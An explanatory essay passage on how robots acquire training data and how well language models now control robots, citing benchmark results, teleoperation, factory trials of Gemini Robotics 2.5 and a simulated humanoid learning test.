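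Jang's group reports that data collection may not have to start from scratch for each new robot. Its DreamZero model predicts both the next frames of video and the robot's next movements. The model adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of data, and 10 to 20 minutes of video from people or another robot improved its performance on unfamiliar tasks by over 42% in relative terms. Both results depended on the cameras having similar viewpoints. The group also reports that on a new task, such as untying a shoelace, the robot usually attempts the right motion but doesn't perform it accurately or reliably.

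The largest recent gains on robot benchmarks came from general-purpose language models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five of these benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August, then to 43% by November. Language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system designed for robots, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

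A test by the robotics company XDOF, with 16 tasks and 30 trials of each, gave similar results on real two-armed robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, 41.2%. The newer model also managed to spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier trials.

These models did not learn robotics from text alone. Vedder says GPT-6 Astra was the first publicly released model of its kind to train on both first-person video of people and records of remotely operated robots. Its success is therefore partly evidence that such data is worth collecting, and does not show that robots need none.

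### A person at the controls

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that robotics is mainly a learning problem. A person can learn to operate almost any humanoid or robot arm remotely within hours, using the machine's own cameras and motors, so the hardware must be good enough for a lot of useful work. But no AI can yet learn to control it as quickly. He says developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, and that still isn't enough for complex, open-ended tasks.

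XDOF's results support the first half of this. The success rate doubled in two months because the model changed, so the robots were already capable of more than the earlier model could make them do. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes another case, in which an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and it painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge after five iterations.

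But a person controlling a robot can show only that its hardware is good enough for the tasks people manage to do with it. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* reports that the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could hold 9 kilograms and another advanced hand only 4, while an average man can lift about 20 with each hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and the robot hands in the article had 17 to 94 sensors. The article is a few years behind current hardware, but the gap in touch was so large that better control alone could not have closed it. An electrician who works partly by feel would struggle with such hands even if she learned the controls quickly.

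Wage differences between countries offer another check on Patel's argument. If remotely operated robots could already do most physical work, companies would hire people in low-wage countries to operate them in high-wage ones. Some do, but mostly for narrow jobs. This suggests that slow movement, breakdowns or price still limit how useful the robots are, even when a person controls them.

A reader of Inference Magazine extended Patel's reasoning. People become good at operating an unfamiliar robot after hours of practice, so the reader argued that an AI that couldn't do the same would not be the result of a true intelligence explosion. The magazine had assumed that AI would design better methods for training robots, and each method needs slow tests on real machines. The reader instead expected AI to operate the robots directly.

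GPT-6 Astra is an early version of this, and it's still clumsy and expensive. In a test by the data company Toloka, it chose and handled the right object 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional control software. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) puts the cost at about $5 per attempt. By the rough figures above, a person making 30 attempts an hour would cost a little over $1 per attempt.

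Language models also tend to understand a task better than they can carry it out. In the simulated RoboColiseum test, four leading models beat a specialised robot system at following instructions and understanding space but lost to it at pouring, opening doors and stocking shelves, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles.

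### Robots that must work before they can learn

The missing data is hard to get from robots because a robot records useful work only once a business deploys it, and a business has little reason to deploy a robot until it is useful. Google once tried to get around this with an "arm farm", where robots practised around the clock with no customers. One group of Google robots made 580,000 attempts at picking objects out of bins, and in 2018 the resulting system could pick up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. The farm produced a lot of data about picking up objects but very little about the work people do in their jobs. Inference Magazine notes that Google later closed the farm.

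Remote operation is one way to collect data on tasks a robot can't yet do, because a person supplies the missing skill. The home robot that 1X put on sale for $20,000 in October 2025 works partly this way. When the owner wants a chore done that the robot doesn't know, a 1X employee can operate it remotely, and the company can train on the resulting data. The customer pays for some of the data collection, but has to let a stranger see inside the house.

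Another way is to start with a narrow job that the robot can already do most of the time. In 2025 the news site Rest of World described robots that restock drinks in about 300 Japanese convenience stores. Workers in Manila watch around 50 robots each and take over when one fails, which happens about 4% of the time. A robot that moved 1,000 bottles a day would need help about 40 times. Each time, the worker would provide an example of how to handle a situation in which the model had failed.

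A robot in this position can also learn by practising, without experts recording every movement. The company Humanoid runs reinforcement learning directly on production tasks, day and night. Its paper *KinetIQ Ascend* reports that success rises with training time on real robots much as it does in the company's simulations, where it reaches 100%. Humanoid expects more robot time to close the remaining gap, but this is an extrapolation by a company that sells robots.

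Once robots are doing a narrow job, data about that job is no longer scarce. If a robot picks up a part every 20 seconds for 20 hours a day, 100 robots make 360,000 attempts a day, and would match the 580,000 attempts of Google's robots in less than two days. But companies will put robots where robots already work, so their records will cover jobs like handling bottles and brackets in great detail and leave out jobs like an electrician's. Remote operation costs more per hour but can provide data on jobs that AI can't yet do at all, so it's the better way to cover more kinds of work.

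Robots are more immediately useful for validation because anyone can see whether a shirt is folded, and XDOF's six robots can complete 480 trials in a day. At that rate, the 300 trials without a failure that support 99% reliability would take less than a day, and 3,000 would take about a week. The results would be good evidence of reliability in other people's homes or factories only if the trials took place there, and moving the robots would then take most of the time.

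### Brackets in a factory, laundry in a simulation

In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable model for turning images and instructions into robot movements. DeepMind tested it in Apptronik's humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

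A working factory is a much better test than a laboratory, and two factories are better than one. But 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts, how long they took or the speed of the line. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true failure rate could be nearly 18%. If they succeeded in 960 of 1,000, it is probably no higher than about 5%. What counts as an attempt also matters. If 96% is the rate for single brackets, a container of ten would be correct only about two thirds of the time.

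The trial is weak evidence of generalisation, because it covered only one task, sorting brackets. The same model's results on other tasks were uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that it closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The previous model had scored 0%, 29% and 0% on these tasks. That is fast progress, but nobody could have used the bracket result to predict the dustpan result.

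The other test is more informative about learning. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, a head camera and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, each in a new scene, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in other rooms, with different lighting, layouts and task details, such as a new melody or a higher shelf. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

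This experiment is close to the right way to test a claim about learning, which is to give a model a fixed amount of experience and then measure its skill. The models had five attempts, about as much practice as a person might get on the first morning of a job, and their weights did not change. The results are good evidence that a general model can learn some physical tasks very quickly, at least in simulation.

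GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 30 attempts at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. It succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts at the other seven tasks, for a total of 61 successes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

A perfect score on ten attempts at a task supports a claim of only about 74% reliability at it. Ten tasks also give only ten observations of whether the model can learn physical work in general. Someone who had tested the model only on the piano, the abacus and the conveyor would have expected it to manage the laundry.
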